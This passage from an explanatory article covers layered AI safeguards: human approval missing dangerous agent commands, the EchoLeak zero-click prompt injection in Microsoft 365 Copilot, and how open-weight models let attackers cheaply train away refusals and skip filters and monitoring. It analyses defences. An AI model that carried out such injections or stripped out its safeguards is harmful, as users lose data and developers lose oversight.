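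The calculation fails if people miss the same attacks as the software. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, the human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed apparently looked acceptable to people too, and approval fatigue made the testers less careful.

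Some attacks also give users no chance to intervene. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection steal data without any action by the user. If the filters miss such an attack, a design that relies on the user to catch it has no further defence.

A developer can reasonably count a phone call before a large payment as a layer of defence, but not a user's approval of an agent's command after dozens of similar requests that afternoon.

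### Why public weights remove most layers

All of this assumes that the developer, or a company using the model, controls the system around it. Someone who downloads a model's weights to misuse it can leave out most of the layers.

| Layer | When the developer runs the model | When an attacker runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | The attacker has to find a way around them | The attacker can remove them cheaply with further training |
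| Input and output filters | They check every request and answer | The attacker doesn't install them |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can spot repeated attempts | The developer has no record of the attempts |
| Repairs | The developer can fix a jailbreak for all users | Existing copies keep the weakness |
| Removal of dangerous training data | The model may lack the knowledge | The model may still lack it, unless the attacker trains it back in |

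The UK AI Security Institute took about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, and five hours to find one for a well-defended model hosted by its developer. Even the 20 minutes may overstate the open-weight model's protection, since an attacker who has removed its refusals no longer needs a jailbreak.

A company that downloads a model for its own customer service can add new defensive layers to it, much as Bayoumi and colleagues did with Qwen and Llama, but it has to build, test and maintain them itself.

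The most promising protection for public weights is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute cites early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it isn't clear how precisely developers can separate the two.

Open-weight models also limit how long the layers around hosted models stay useful. In late 2025, the institute put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, based on outside estimates. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its safeguards can keep that ability from most attackers for roughly that long, as long as other companies protect their models equally well. The institute values this delay because it gives governments and companies time to strengthen whatever the new ability threatens. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for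 example, they would repair as many of those flaws as possible before an unprotected model can find them too.
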